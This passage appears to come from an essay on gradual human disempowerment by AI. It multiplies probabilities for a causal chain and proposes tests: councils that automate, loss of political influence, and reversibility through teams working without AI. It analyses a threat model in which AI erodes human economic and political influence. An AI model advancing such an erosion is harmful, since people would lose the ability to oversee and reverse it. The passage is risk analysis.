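| People cannot reverse the process | 30% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives 6%. If trials proved the first claim beyond doubt, the total would rise only to 7.5%. Someone who had correctly forecast what happened to all of 40 agencies would be credible about the forty-first, but that record would show little about whether a whole society could recover.

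If skills turned out to survive heavy delegation, this particular causal chain would fail, but that would not settle the matter either. Kulveit and colleagues worry mostly that institutions will stop needing people's work, which could happen even if workers remain as skilled as ever. To test that, researchers would have to look at how institutions behave. They could check, for instance, whether councils that automate most of their work become less likely to change a policy after complaints from residents than similar councils that automate later.

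The third claim is harder to test because it concerns how whole economies and political systems affect one another. The ozone scientists had at least measured the reactions behind their simulation, but nobody has yet measured how strongly a loss of economic influence leads to a loss of political influence when AI is the cause.

People can test reversibility on a growing scale, as long as they can still go back. One team can work without AI for a month, then an agency, then perhaps a ministry. Each success would make it less likely that delegation at that level is irreversible. It would be weaker evidence about a whole country, where thousands of organisations would have to take work back at once and might compete for the few people who still knew how to do it.
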